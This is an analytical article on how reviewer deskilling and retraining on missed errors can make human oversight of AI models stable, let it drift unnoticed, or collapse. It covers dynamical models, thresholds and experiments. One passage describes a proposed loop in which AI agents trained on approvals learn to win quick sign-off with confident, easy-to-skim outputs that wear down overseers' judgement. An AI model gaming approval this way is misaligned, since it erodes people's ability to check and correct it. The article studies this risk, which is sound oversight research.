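# When reviewer skill and AI model error feed each other: thresholds between stable oversight, hidden drift and collapse

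## The loop between reviewers and the model they train

Many organisations have reviewers approve or correct an AI model's outputs before anyone acts on them. The reviewers filter the current model's mistakes, and they also produce data that a developer can use to train the next version, because each approval or correction pairs a case with an answer that a person has accepted.

The arrangement becomes a feedback loop if the reviewers' ability depends on the model. People who rely on a model's answers get less practice working out their own, and may become worse at noticing a wrong one. The errors they miss enter the training data as correct answers. Whether the reviewers and the model then settle into a steady state, drift or collapse depends mostly on how fast people lose and regain skill and how strongly the model picks up the errors they miss.

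### One invoice on its way round

Suppose a firm pays a contractor to replace a roof, and the model proposes categorizing the invoice as "repairs", an expense of the current year. The proposal is wrong, because a new roof normally counts as an investment whose cost the firm should spread over many years. An accountant who works through the invoice will probably correct the category, and the corrected pair goes into the training set. But an accountant who has already approved four hundred proposals that day, nearly all of them right, may only glance at this one and approve it too. The wrong category then goes into the training set with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one. The retrained model is slightly more likely to propose "repairs" for new roofs, and the next reviewer who looks up how the firm treated such invoices finds that "repairs" was approved before. This example is invented,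 but such systems exist, including an accounting platform that retrains its model on reviewers' corrections.

Reviewer skill (written s) is the probability that a reviewer working without AI help catches a given error of an ordinary kind. Reliance is the share of the judging that the reviewer leaves to the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) similarly distinguishes a reviewer who defers to an aid from one whose competence has deteriorated. The distinction matters because a reviewer who has only been deferring can start judging again right away, while one whose skill has declined needs retraining.

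The model's mistakes also come in two kinds. Visible error (ε) is the rate of new errors that a skilled reviewer can catch, such as the first misfiled roof. Hidden error (h) is the share of outputs that are wrong in ways the model learned from errors reviewers missed. Routine review does not catch these outputs because the precedents now match the mistake.

### Two couplings

Relying on the model wears down reviewers' skill, an effect we call the skill coupling. Some of the effect is immediate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount contrary information, which discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. More slowly, reviewers also lose skill because they practice less.

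If reliance on the AI stays constant, the loss of skill is predictable. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a learner who hands a fixed share of tasks to an AI, gains skill on the remaining tasks and loses it on the delegated ones. Skill approaches a single level from any starting point above zero. If the learner delegates half the tasks and forgetting is twice as strong as learning, that level is one third of full skill. Delegating less reverses the loss.

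When reviewers miss errors, model error rises. This is the error coupling. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), in which students labelled posts while seeing a model's suggestions, raises the concern that if the model updates as they work, students who accept wrong suggestions may reinforce its mistakes. However, the domain experts in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) mostly recognised incorrect pre-filled labels, although they took less initiative in adding labels of their own.

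The error coupling can also be mild. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier labelled part of its own new training data in each round, with no reviewer. Its bias towards answering "dog" grew by 0.3 per cent when it labelled half of the new samples and by 0.8 per cent when it labelled four fifths. Its overall accuracy still improved, because the training set kept growing.

When both couplings operate, a small loss of reviewer skill can lead to further loss. Reviewers miss more errors, and the next model learns some of them. Reviewers then find less to correct and mistake this for improvement, so they leave more of the judging to the model, practise less and lose more skill. The total loss depends on how large this second loss is compared with the first. If each pass round the loop produces half the loss of the previous one, an initial loss of one point adds up to two points (1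 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each pass produces nine tenths of the previous loss, the total is ten points. If each pass produces a larger loss than the previous one, the total grows until it meets some limit, such as skill reaching zero.

When reviewers notice errors, they trust the model less and take back some of the judging, which gives them practice and tends to restrain the loop. Hidden errors tend to drive the loop because they don't prompt this response.

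Either half of the loop can be dangerous on its own. When Huang and Vishnoi let the learner delegate more whenever the AI did better, their model had two possible end states, one with high skill and one with low, although the AI itself never changed. The error coupling can also lead to different outcomes. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied a model that a firm retrains on human decisions which the model has influenced. Even though people do not lose skill in this setup, the process can settle at several levels of quality, some of them poor. Their experiment was encouraging within its limited scope. The 1,408 participants solved packing puzzles with a model's help and often improved on its suggestions, and the researchers projected that the process would settle at about 92 per cent of the best possible score. Neither coupling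 is dangerous in its simplest form, where reliance is fixed in the first and reviewers reliably improve on the model in the second, but joining them puts both conditions at risk.

### From control rooms to AI agents

The skill coupling is much older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it for operators of automated industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching does not maintain the skills needed to take over. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people retrieve well only what they use often, and build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Yet the operator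 needs more skill than normal during a takeover, because it usually means that something unusual has gone wrong.

Two of her other observations apply to reviewers almost unchanged. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, so those plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

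Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan use a numerical example to show how an organisation can end up doing the opposite. A better automated checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. The organisation then decides that routine practice is no longer worthwhile and drops it. When the checker first fails, its people detect 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with the 75 per cent they would have detected with the weaker checker.

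Bainbridge's control systems did not learn from their operators. An operator whose skills had faded could mishandle an emergency, but could not make next year's controller worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August, describe how overseers can have this effect on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In their account, developers train agents on human feedback and judge them by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. A tired or disengaged overseer approves quickly and accepts a rationale because it reads fluently. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training favours whatever obtains them, such as confident summaries, less friction and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs weaken the overseer's judgement further. This can happen without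 anyone intending it, because the measured target, approval, can differ from the intended one, which is correct action that somebody has properly scrutinised.

This loop is a little wider than the one in the invoice example, because the model learns to win approval as well as to repeat particular mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue for the loop from evidence about its separate links, but they do not measure it, and they call it a "potential" feedback loop. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it does not establish how large or lasting the loss of skill is. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026)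 surveys the evidence on cognition more broadly and concludes that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a modelling hypothesis.

### Equilibrium, basin, threshold, hysteresis

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that influence each other as they change over time, has standard terms for how such a loop can behave. A driver with a navigation aid can illustrate them. Her state consists of two numbers, how well she finds her way unaided and how often she uses the aid.

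An equilibrium is a state in which neither number changes, because the practice she gets exactly makes up for what she forgets. It is stable if small disturbances die out. For example, she follows the aid everywhere on a two-week holiday and comes home slightly rusty, but a month later her skill is back to its earlier level. It is unstable if small disturbances grow. In that case, once she is slightly rusty, she turns the aid on for trips she used to manage alone and gets rustier.

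A driver may have two stable equilibria, one in which she knows the city and seldom needs help, and another in which she cannot cross it alone. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) computed the basin of each equilibrium, meaning the set of starting states that lead to it, for a person whose competence and reliance change together. If the user can reconstruct how the tool works, as with a map, someone who never learned the skill ends up dependent once the tool's availability exceeds about 0.38 of the maximum, while a well-trained person does so only above about 0.87. Between these values, two people with the same tool can end up in opposite states because of what each had learned beforehand. Satellite navigation hides its workings, and in Krakauer's model prior skill gives no protection against a tool that is opaque enough. These figures come from his equations, not from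 observations of drivers.

"Threshold" has two meanings, and confusing them leads to bad advice. It can mean the boundary between two basins. The glossary of *Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands* uses it roughly this way, for an unstable state from which any small deviation may push the system into another state. It can also mean, as in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the value of a parameter at which a stable equilibrium disappears. A parameter is a quantity set from outside, such as the availability of the aid. A driver who has crossed a basin boundary can return to the skilled equilibrium after one large enough intervention, such as a month of lessons. If that equilibrium no longer exists, the effect of the lessons will fade unless someone also changes the conditions.

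Hysteresis means that restoring the earlier conditions is not enough to restore the earlier state. The driver loses her skill when the aid becomes available on every trip. Returning to last year's availability does not bring the skill back, because she now uses the aid on trips she once made without it. Availability has to fall much further before she relearns the city. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar effect for a population of workers who choose between working alone and using AI. On a scale where fully skilled work alone is worth 1, most workers switch to AI when its basic benefit rises to about 0.925, and they do not switch back until it falls to about 0.325. The gap between these two points depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When the model included each worker's own history of practice, with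 skills changing about as fast as habits, the gap narrowed, with switching points at 0.79 and 0.96.

### Three outcomes

The good outcome for reviewers and a model that learns from them is **stable oversight**, in which reviewer skill stays high and total model error, visible plus hidden, stays low. The effects of disturbances such as a busy season or a poor model release fade.

In **slow undetected drift**, total model error rises over many training rounds while the caught-error rate (v), the share of outputs that reviewers find wrong, stays flat or falls. Suppose the model makes 50 visible errors in 1,000 invoices and reviewers catch 40. The total error is 5 per cent and the caught-error rate is 4 per cent. Some years later, in another 1,000 invoices, the model makes 50 visible errors and 30 hidden ones, and reviewers catch only 30 of the visible errors. Total error has risen to 8 per cent,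 but the caught-error rate has fallen to 3 per cent. Managers normally see only the caught-error rate, so the model appears to be improving. Sühr and colleagues make the general point that a company which does not pay to measure the truth cannot tell a downward spiral from continuous improvement.

**Runaway entrenchment** is a collapse with hysteresis: reviewers lose their skill, the model's errors become the accepted labels, and removing the original cause does not restore the skill. For example, if reviewers began approving without looking during a rush of work, they will not recover when the rush ends, because they can no longer judge the work and the archive they would relearn from contains the errors. Nobody has yet shown a deployed system in this state.

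### What a modeller has to supply

Predicting which of these outcomes will occur requires an equation for skill, an equation for model error, and measured values for the parameters in both. Gan and Gan state the accounting that underlies any skill equation, in which future capacity to check equals the current capacity that survives plus whatever practice and training newly take effect. The error equation must similarly account for the errors that enter the model at each retraining and those that leave it.

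The skill equation must also include something about the model, at least through reliance, and the error equation must include reviewer skill. Most published models meet only one of these conditions. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, couple human capability to delegation and find an abrupt collapse once AI capability passes about 0.85, but reviewers in their model do not retrain the AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop from human cognition through data quality to model capability and back to human cognition. But their equation for human cognition contains no model term, and the modeller sets the degree of offloading by hand. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, come closer, because human skill and model skill affect each other through a shared archive.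 But their term for learning from human feedback grows with the number of queries, however little the people giving the feedback know.

The parameters are the hardest part to supply. The modeller needs to know how fast skill grows with practice and fades without it, how reliance responds to the model's apparent performance, and what fraction of missed errors the next model reproduces. Without these numbers, the modeller can show that a collapse is possible but not whether a given organisation is close to one. Gan and Gan propose estimating the reviewers' parameters from tests of how many errors they detect, and taking the delay before new training becomes effective from the organisation's own training records.

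## Writing the equation for skill

An equation for reviewer skill gives the rates at which practice builds skill and disuse erodes it. Both rates depend on how much the reviewer relies on the AI, so the modeller also needs a rule for reliance. Published models differ on all three, and some of their most alarming results come from the modeller's choices rather than from data.

### Practice, disuse and reliance

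The simplest rule makes the gain from practice proportional to what the person has yet to learn. A reviewer with a skill of 0.4 then learns twice as fast as one with a skill of 0.7, because the gap to full skill is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Disuse removes skill in proportion to how much there is to lose. If s stands for skill, r for reliance, L for the speed of learning and F for the speed of forgetting, then

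ds/dt = L(1 − r)(1 − s) − F r s

where ds/dt is the rate at which skill changes. The reviewer practises on the share 1 − r of the work and forgets through the share r. L divided by F is the learning-to-loss ratio: how fast skill grows with practice, divided by how fast it fades without it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use this rule with L equal to F, so an analyst who spends half her time using AI ends up with half her potential skill.

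Under this rule, a complete beginner learns fastest. Park and colleagues instead assume that people build on what they already know, as a student needs algebra before calculus. They make the gain proportional to existing skill as well as to the gap, so learning is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near mastery. They also add 0.01 to the skill term so that someone who has lost all skill can learn again.

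The choice between these rules matters a great deal. The table shows where skill settles under each rule if reliance stays constant, calculated with Park and colleagues' speeds (L = 0.05 and F = 0.03).

| Reliance | Skill if beginners learn fastest | Skill if learning builds on existing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | below 0.01 |

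The two rules give similar results at low reliance. At a reliance of 0.7, a reviewer keeps about two fifths of full skill under one rule and almost none under the other. A modeller who chooses the second rule has therefore assumed much of the collapse before modelling how people respond to AI.

Modellers disagree even more about what drives reliance. They can hold it constant, make it depend on how the person's results compare with the AI's, or let people copy each other. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, combines the simple skill rule with copying and finds that a population's return from AI depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. Frigerio and colleagues add an opposing effect, in which AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive, and so less valuable, as more people produce it. Their model has alternative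 stable states only when the loss of skill outweighs this crowding. Crowding probably matters less for reviewers, because an approval doesn't need to be original.

### Two equations and two end states

Huang and Vishnoi study a learner who faces many similar tasks, hands a share r of them to an AI, and receives marks from an outside evaluator. If K stands for the AI's skill, on the same scale as the learner's, their equations are

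ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − r)(1 − s) − F r s]

dr/dt = c r(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − K)²]

The square bracket in the first equation repeats the simple rule. Time is measured in units that make L equal to 1, so F is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near both ends. Huang and Vishnoi borrow it from the geometry of probabilities and present it as a mathematical convenience, not a finding about how people learn. Because the factor multiplies both gain and loss, it doesn't change where they balance.

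In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the learner's expected loss on a task done alone, and (1 − K)² is the AI's. Reliance grows when the learner's loss is larger than the AI's and shrinks when it is smaller. The constant c sets how quickly the learner reacts. The factor r(1 − r) keeps reliance between 0 and 1, and also means that a learner who has never used the AI never starts.

Suppose first that reliance stays fixed, so that only the skill equation operates. As skill rises, practice adds less and disuse removes more, which means that gain and loss are equal at exactly one level:

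s = (1 − r) / (1 − r + F r)

Skill rises when it is below this level and falls when it is above it. If F is 2, a learner who hands over a tenth of the tasks settles at a skill of 0.82, and one who hands over nine tenths settles at 0.05, whatever their starting skill.

If reliance were fixed, a learner who hands over half the tasks would settle at a skill of one third. But when reliance can change and the AI's skill is 0.5, this learner does worse than the AI and starts to hand over more. Skill then falls further, which raises reliance again, until the learner reaches a stable state of complete reliance and no skill. A learner who outperforms the AI relies on it less, practises more and moves towards full skill, which is also a stable state.

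Between them lies another equilibrium. Inside the range from 0 to 1, reliance stands still only when the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so s must equal K. Putting K into the balance between practice and disuse and solving for reliance gives

r = (1 − K) / (1 − K + F K)

With F at 2, this is 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.8. Mathematicians call this kind of equilibrium a saddle because it resembles the low point of a mountain ridge. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest there, but a slight push to either side sends it into one of the valleys. The starting states that lead to the saddle form a curve that separates the two basins.

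For example, two learners can start on opposite sides of the boundary only because one uses the AI more. Both have a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, and F is 2. The first hands over 25 per cent of the tasks. The practice term in the bracket is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the disuse term is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, so skill rises, the learner begins to beat the AI, and reliance falls. The second hands over 40 per cent. The practice term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the disuse term is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so skill drops below the AI's and reliance grows.

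Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary runs from no skill and no reliance to full skill and full reliance without ever sloping downwards. More skilled people can therefore tolerate at least as much reliance as less skilled ones. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that skill and reliance always settle rather than cycling for ever. A higher speed c enlarges the low-skill basin among people who are worse than the AI, because they come to rely on the AI faster, and shrinks the basin among people who are better, because they stop relying on the AI sooner.

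### Better AI and early gains

At every skill level, a better AI lowers the boundary or leaves it unchanged. A learner exactly as good as the AI can safely hand over up to a third of the tasks when the AI's skill is 0.5, but only a ninth when it is 0.8. With the better AI, the learner has to reach a higher level before the comparison starts to favour working alone, and a learner near the top has little skill left to gain from practice and a lot to lose from disuse.

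Huang and Vishnoi show that, for any learner who starts with partial skill and some reliance, a good enough AI puts the starting state in the low-skill basin. The high-skill end state stays stable as long as the AI's skill is below 1, but in this model a better AI reduces the number of starting points from which people reach it. The threshold is a boundary between basins, and an organisation can cross it because the AI has improved, even though its staff have changed nothing.

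The decline can be hard to see at first. Suppose F is 2 and c is 3, and a learner with a skill of 0.4 hands 30 per cent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The average loss per task is 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI, so the AI helps immediately. The learner's skill rises for a while, to about 0.43, because they still practise on most tasks. But their reliance on the AI is also growing, and eventually disuse outweighs practice and skill starts to fall towards zero.

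Huang and Vishnoi prove that such an advantage always ends, at the latest when the same person, practising without AI, would have matched the AI. In their equations, an unaided learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 needs 0.74 units of time to reach 0.5, but 10.9 to reach 0.9. A better AI can thus extend the period when everything seems to be going well, and the short evaluations organisations usually run before adopting a tool may fall entirely within it.

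This theorem assumes, optimistically, that practice eventually brings every unaided person to full skill. If a reviewer could never get beyond 0.8 by practising, an AI with a skill of 0.9 would remain more skilled, and relying on it would not lower the quality of the work, though the reviewer would still lose the ability to check the AI's work.

### How much the result depends on the details

Huang and Vishnoi tested whether the two end states persist when the model is changed. They replaced the squared loss with other powers, added noise to the learner's reactions, and split skill into two abilities that fade at different speeds. In each case, some starting states still led to high skill and others to low skill. Most of this evidence comes from simulations and partial analysis, since the full proofs cover only the basic model.

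In one variant, people also learn by studying the AI's answers, so their skill no longer falls to zero under complete reliance. It settles at half the AI's skill when this learning is as strong as forgetting. But people who were better than the AI decline towards its level. In another variant, the AI's output depends partly on the user's own skill, as it might when writing a research paper. This weakens the pressure to delegate, though it can still enlarge the low-skill basin for skilled users, who get more out of the tool.

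In the variant most relevant to reviewers, learners can misjudge the AI's skill. If they overestimate it, they keep increasing their reliance after they have become better than the AI, and the low-skill basin grows. This cannot happen in the basic model, because the evaluator marks everyone's work correctly. Reviewers usually have no such evaluator and can mistake their own missed errors for an improvement in the AI. Anyone applying these equations to review work should therefore replace K in the reliance equation with the AI's apparent skill, and let that rise as reviewer skill falls.

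Huang and Vishnoi also explain how to fit the model to records of who did which task and how well. They illustrate the method with invented data covering four periods of 50 tasks each. The learner's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while reliance rises from 0.20 to 0.38, and the AI's skill is 0.80. The fit gives a forgetting strength of about 2.4 and puts the saddle at a reliance of about 0.10, so the learner started on the wrong side of the boundary. People tend to choose which tasks they do themselves, which biases the record, so the method needs data from randomly assigned tasks that people do without AI. Few organisations collect this.

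### Adding social pressure

Park and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their equations, in the same notation, are

ds/dt = L(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − r) − F s r

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[c(K − s) + m r]

The first equation uses the rule that learning builds on existing skill. In the second, reliance still grows when the AI is better than people, but it also grows because others are using the AI. The constant m sets the strength of this social pressure, and the r beside it is the group's average reliance. The standard values for c and m are both 0.5.

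With these values, the bracket in the reliance equation is zero when s equals K + r. People's skill must therefore exceed the AI's capability by the group's current reliance just to stop reliance from growing. At an AI capability of 0.85, this puts the saddle at a skill of 0.94 and a reliance of 0.09. Without social pressure, the saddle would be at a skill of 0.85 and a reliance of 0.20, and a workforce could stay on the safe side of it much more easily.

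The state with no skill and complete reliance is stable, and Park and colleagues call it near-absorbing because it is hard to leave. Learning in this model requires existing skill, so when skill is close to zero, practice adds almost nothing to it. Even if the AI disappears, skill at first grows by only 0.0005 per unit of time (0.05 × 0.01). The researchers conclude from this that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

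Solving the paper's equation shows that skill climbs from zero to half of its full level in about 92 units of time, not the roughly 2,000 given in the supplement. The supplement's figure matches 1 divided by 0.0005, which treats the slow start as if it lasted throughout, but learning speeds up as skill returns. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. Each simulation covers 200 units, so a society without AI would regain half of its skill in less than half the length of one run. The harder problem is that the AI normally remains available, and people with little skill have strong reason to keep using it.

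Park and colleagues also test the objection that AI frees people to develop other abilities. In a version with two skills and an AI that handles only one of them, people who put all the time they save into the other skill end up slightly more capable overall. When the AI becomes good at both, both skills collapse. Even in the first case, reviewers would still lose the skill that review requires.

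### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues located the collapse at an AI capability of about 0.85 by simulating 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs at each capability level. At each step a person either did a task and learned, or delegated it and forgot, with some random variation. In the final steps, average skill stayed above 0.80 where AI capability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The researchers placed the threshold where average skill falls most steeply as AI capability rises.

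In the averaged equations, which leave out random variation, the high-skill state remains stable until AI capability reaches 1, so no equilibrium disappears at the steepest point of the curve. Park and colleagues recognise this and attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the basin boundary.

A simpler explanation is where the simulations start. Every run begins with an average skill of about 0.8 and a reliance of about 0.1. At an AI capability of 0.85, the saddle is at a skill of 0.94 and a reliance of 0.09, so the runs start with less skill and more reliance than at the saddle, and the printed equations take them to the low-skill state even without randomness. At the same AI capability, a group that started with a skill of 0.95 and a reliance of 0.02 would keep its skill, as would the original group if there were no social pressure. The supplement is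 consistent with this explanation, since it reports a threshold of 0.85 ± 0.03 in the noise-free equations as well.

The figure therefore describes one starting state under one set of assumptions, not a general threshold between safe and dangerous levels of AI capability. Reproducing it also requires the researchers' code, because the simulations use a parameter called scope (the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform) that is missing from both printed equations.

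To defend the threshold, Park and colleagues varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, the social pressure, the scope and the sensitivity of reliance, one at a time. The threshold stayed between about 0.83 and 0.93, although, according to the supplement, some of these ranges come from an earlier round with different standard values. These checks make it unlikely that the steep fall depends on the exact value of one parameter. The outcome still depends on the starting state, however, and in another supplementary figure the same parameters lead to different outcomes from different initial skills. The researchers say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis derived from the model.

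### Exam scores and school scores

To compare the threshold with real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on a test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average it over four tests: general knowledge, short programming problems, medical licensing and the US bar exam. The average is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, the newest model they include. By this measure, the danger zone began in March 2023.

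The scale has little room left at the top. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, already reaches the cap on two of the four tests, and any model that matches or exceeds the experts on all four scores 1. The measure is also sensitive near the threshold, since a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average from 0.86 to 0.83. The equation subtracts human skill from AI capability, so both must be measured on the same task. A firm cannot learn from an exam score how its model compares with its own accountants at categorising invoices. Park and colleagues accept that tests may exaggerate real competence and treat their values as upper bounds.

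Their main comparison with data uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The skill equation, with three parameters, accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line for each country accounts for 98.1 per cent but needs 30 parameters. The skill equation scores better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

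The weak point is that Park and colleagues use each country's rate of internet adoption as a proxy for reliance. Having an internet connection does not mean that someone has delegated any mathematics, and nearly all of the period came before generative AI. Schools also changed in many other ways over those two decades. The researchers reply that the decline began before the pandemic and that a rival explanation would have to track internet adoption across 15 countries, but they agree that the data cannot establish a cause.

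Even a perfect fit to the school data would be little evidence for a threshold. The two end states arise because reliance responds to skill, and the fit does not test that response because the researchers supplied internet adoption to the skill equation as an external input and did not use the reliance equation. Their fitted forgetting speed, 0.004, is also well below the 0.03 in the threshold simulations, and they note that slower forgetting raises the threshold. They estimated other forgetting speeds from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but those estimates also concern how skill decays, not how reliance responds to it.

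### People who plan ahead

The people in both models are short-sighted. They rely on the AI when it does better today and ignore the effect on their skill, so the trap might disappear if they thought ahead. Several researchers have modelled people who deliberately choose how to use AI. Some study a single decision about how much to delegate and check, which can explain how someone organises a task but not how their skill changes over time. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, let people of differing skill choose how much effort to make with an AI's help. Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, consider someone who must sometimes work without AI, and find that the best policy is to use it whenever possible for some tasks and never for others. The choice for each task depends on how often it comes up, how fast the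 skill fades and how often the AI is available.

A manager who foresees the loss of skill may still accept it. Caosun and Aral analyse a manager who knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill and weighs present against future output. In one of their examples, fully skilled work without AI is worth 1 and the AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally. The manager adopts the AI once its contribution exceeds 0.75, but adoption leaves the worker worse off in the long run unless the contribution exceeds 1.25. Between these values, the manager knowingly accepts a permanent loss because the gains come first.

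Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker would have been better off if nobody had adopted the AI. This can happen when the manager cares less about the future than the worker does, or ignores the value of the worker's skill elsewhere. They also find that workers can diverge permanently. If the AI's usefulness depends little on expertise, experienced workers may reach their full potential while novices lose all their skill. They use the simple skill equation, in which beginners learn fastest, so this split does not depend on assuming that people with no skill can hardly learn.

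### AI quality as a constant

Huang and Vishnoi, like Park and colleagues, treat the AI's skill, K, as a fixed number. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the feedback runs through skill and reliance, and they state that it does not run through retraining. In one variant, the AI improves, but along a curve they set in advance. As it improves, the basin boundary moves down past learners who were previously safe. Park and colleagues list the fixed K as a limitation and expect that a rising K would bring dependency sooner.

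Neither model includes any effect of reviewers on the AI, so K stays the same even if a reviewer approves a thousand wrong invoices. If the AI were retrained on reviewers' decisions, its true skill could fall while its apparent skill rose, increasing reliance on it.

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) does connect the two sides, using an economic model in which the AI learns from a shared record of workers' past work. Workers who do a task themselves add new information to the record, while those who delegate mostly repeat information the AI already had. Workers above a critical skill level keep practising and become experts, and those below it become dependent on the AI. No individual has a reason to protect the shared record. In one version of the model, a planner who took the record into account would cut average AI use from 73 to 40 per cent, although a group of dependent workers would remain.

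In Cai's model, though, delegation makes the record less informative, whereas a missed error in the review loop makes it wrong.

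## Writing the equation for model error

An equation for model error calculates the quality of the next model from the quality of the current model and its reviewers. It has to count both the errors that reviewers miss and any right answers they change to wrong ones.

### From one model to the next

Sühr and colleagues describe this step with a curve. The horizontal axis shows how good the model's answers are, and the vertical axis shows how good people's final decisions are when they use the model, both measured against the truth. If people turn a model that scores 70 per cent into decisions that score 80 per cent, the curve passes through the point (70, 80).

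The firm then trains a new model on those decisions. If the new model learns them perfectly, it also scores 80 per cent. On the graph, retraining is a horizontal step from the curve to the 45-degree line, where model and decisions are equally good. People then work with the new model, and the process repeats. Where the curve lies above the line, people improve on the model's answers, so each version is better than the last. The opposite happens where the curve lies below the line. Where the two cross, retraining no longer changes the quality.

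Sühr and colleagues call such a crossing a stable point, meaning only that quality stays the same from one version to the next. Small disturbances may still grow. If a gently rising curve passes from above the line to below it, a slightly worse model improves and a slightly better one declines, so quality returns to the crossing. If the curve passes from below the line to above it, quality moves away from the crossing on both sides, and the crossing is a boundary between two basins. Two firms with almost equally good first models could then end up with models of very different quality.

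The theory allows the curve to have any shape, and a simple version shows where reviewer skill enters. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. Reviewers judge every answer, correct a share s of the wrong ones, and mistakenly change a share w of the right ones. The share of labels that are right is then

p + s(1 − p) − w p

The second term is what reviewers fix, and the third is what they spoil. The two terms are equal at p = s / (s + w), where the curve crosses the line. The table uses w = 0.02.

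| Reviewer skill | Labels that are right if the model is 90% right | Model quality at which retraining settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 89.2% | 83.3% |

Reviewers with a skill of 0.8 improve this model, while those with a skill of 0.1 make it worse. The decline could take many versions, because each retraining closes only 12 per cent of the distance to the final error level when skill is 0.1, compared with 82 per cent when it is 0.8.

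When reviewers rely on the model and check only half of its answers, they repair half as many wrong answers and spoil half as many correct ones. Quality then changes more slowly but settles at the same level, whereas a loss of skill lowers that level.

This version has one crossing for each level of skill, so it cannot produce a sudden collapse while skill stays constant. It could have several crossings if skill depended on model quality. It also treats all wrong answers as equally easy to catch, so it does not distinguish visible from hidden error.

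### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues measured part of a real curve with their packing puzzles. People chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to pack the most valuable load under a weight limit. They had three minutes for each of ten puzzles. A computer can find the best load, so the researchers knew how good every answer was. They analysed 1,289 of the 1,408 participants, after removing those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average loads were worth between 72 and 92 per cent of the best possible value.

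People who saw the weakest model's recommendations reached 89.4 per cent, far above the model itself. This was slightly below the 90.9 per cent that people reached alone, though the difference could be due to chance. With the best model, people reached 92.6 per cent. A 20-point difference between models therefore changed the score of the final decisions by only about three points.

Because the curve is so flat, convergence is fast. If we draw a straight line through these two results, a firm that started with the weakest model would have a model at about 89 per cent after the first retraining and about 92 per cent after the second. This matches the researchers' projection, which joins the results for all six models.

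The projected 92 per cent is also the top of the range the researchers tested. With the best model, people gained half a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would raise or lower the score of a model at 96 per cent. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved on all six models, and the curve did not reach the line within the tested range.

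Bonuses made no measurable difference. People without a bonus averaged 89.7 per cent, and those offered 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70 averaged between 88.6 and 90 per cent. The researchers varied the bonus only for people working without a model, so they had to assume that money would not matter more for people working with a model.

They also did not run the retraining loop. They trained all six models on perfect solutions, because training each model on the previous group's answers would have required running the experiments in sequence. They checked afterwards that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of quality, but those models might make different kinds of mistakes, which people might find harder to notice.

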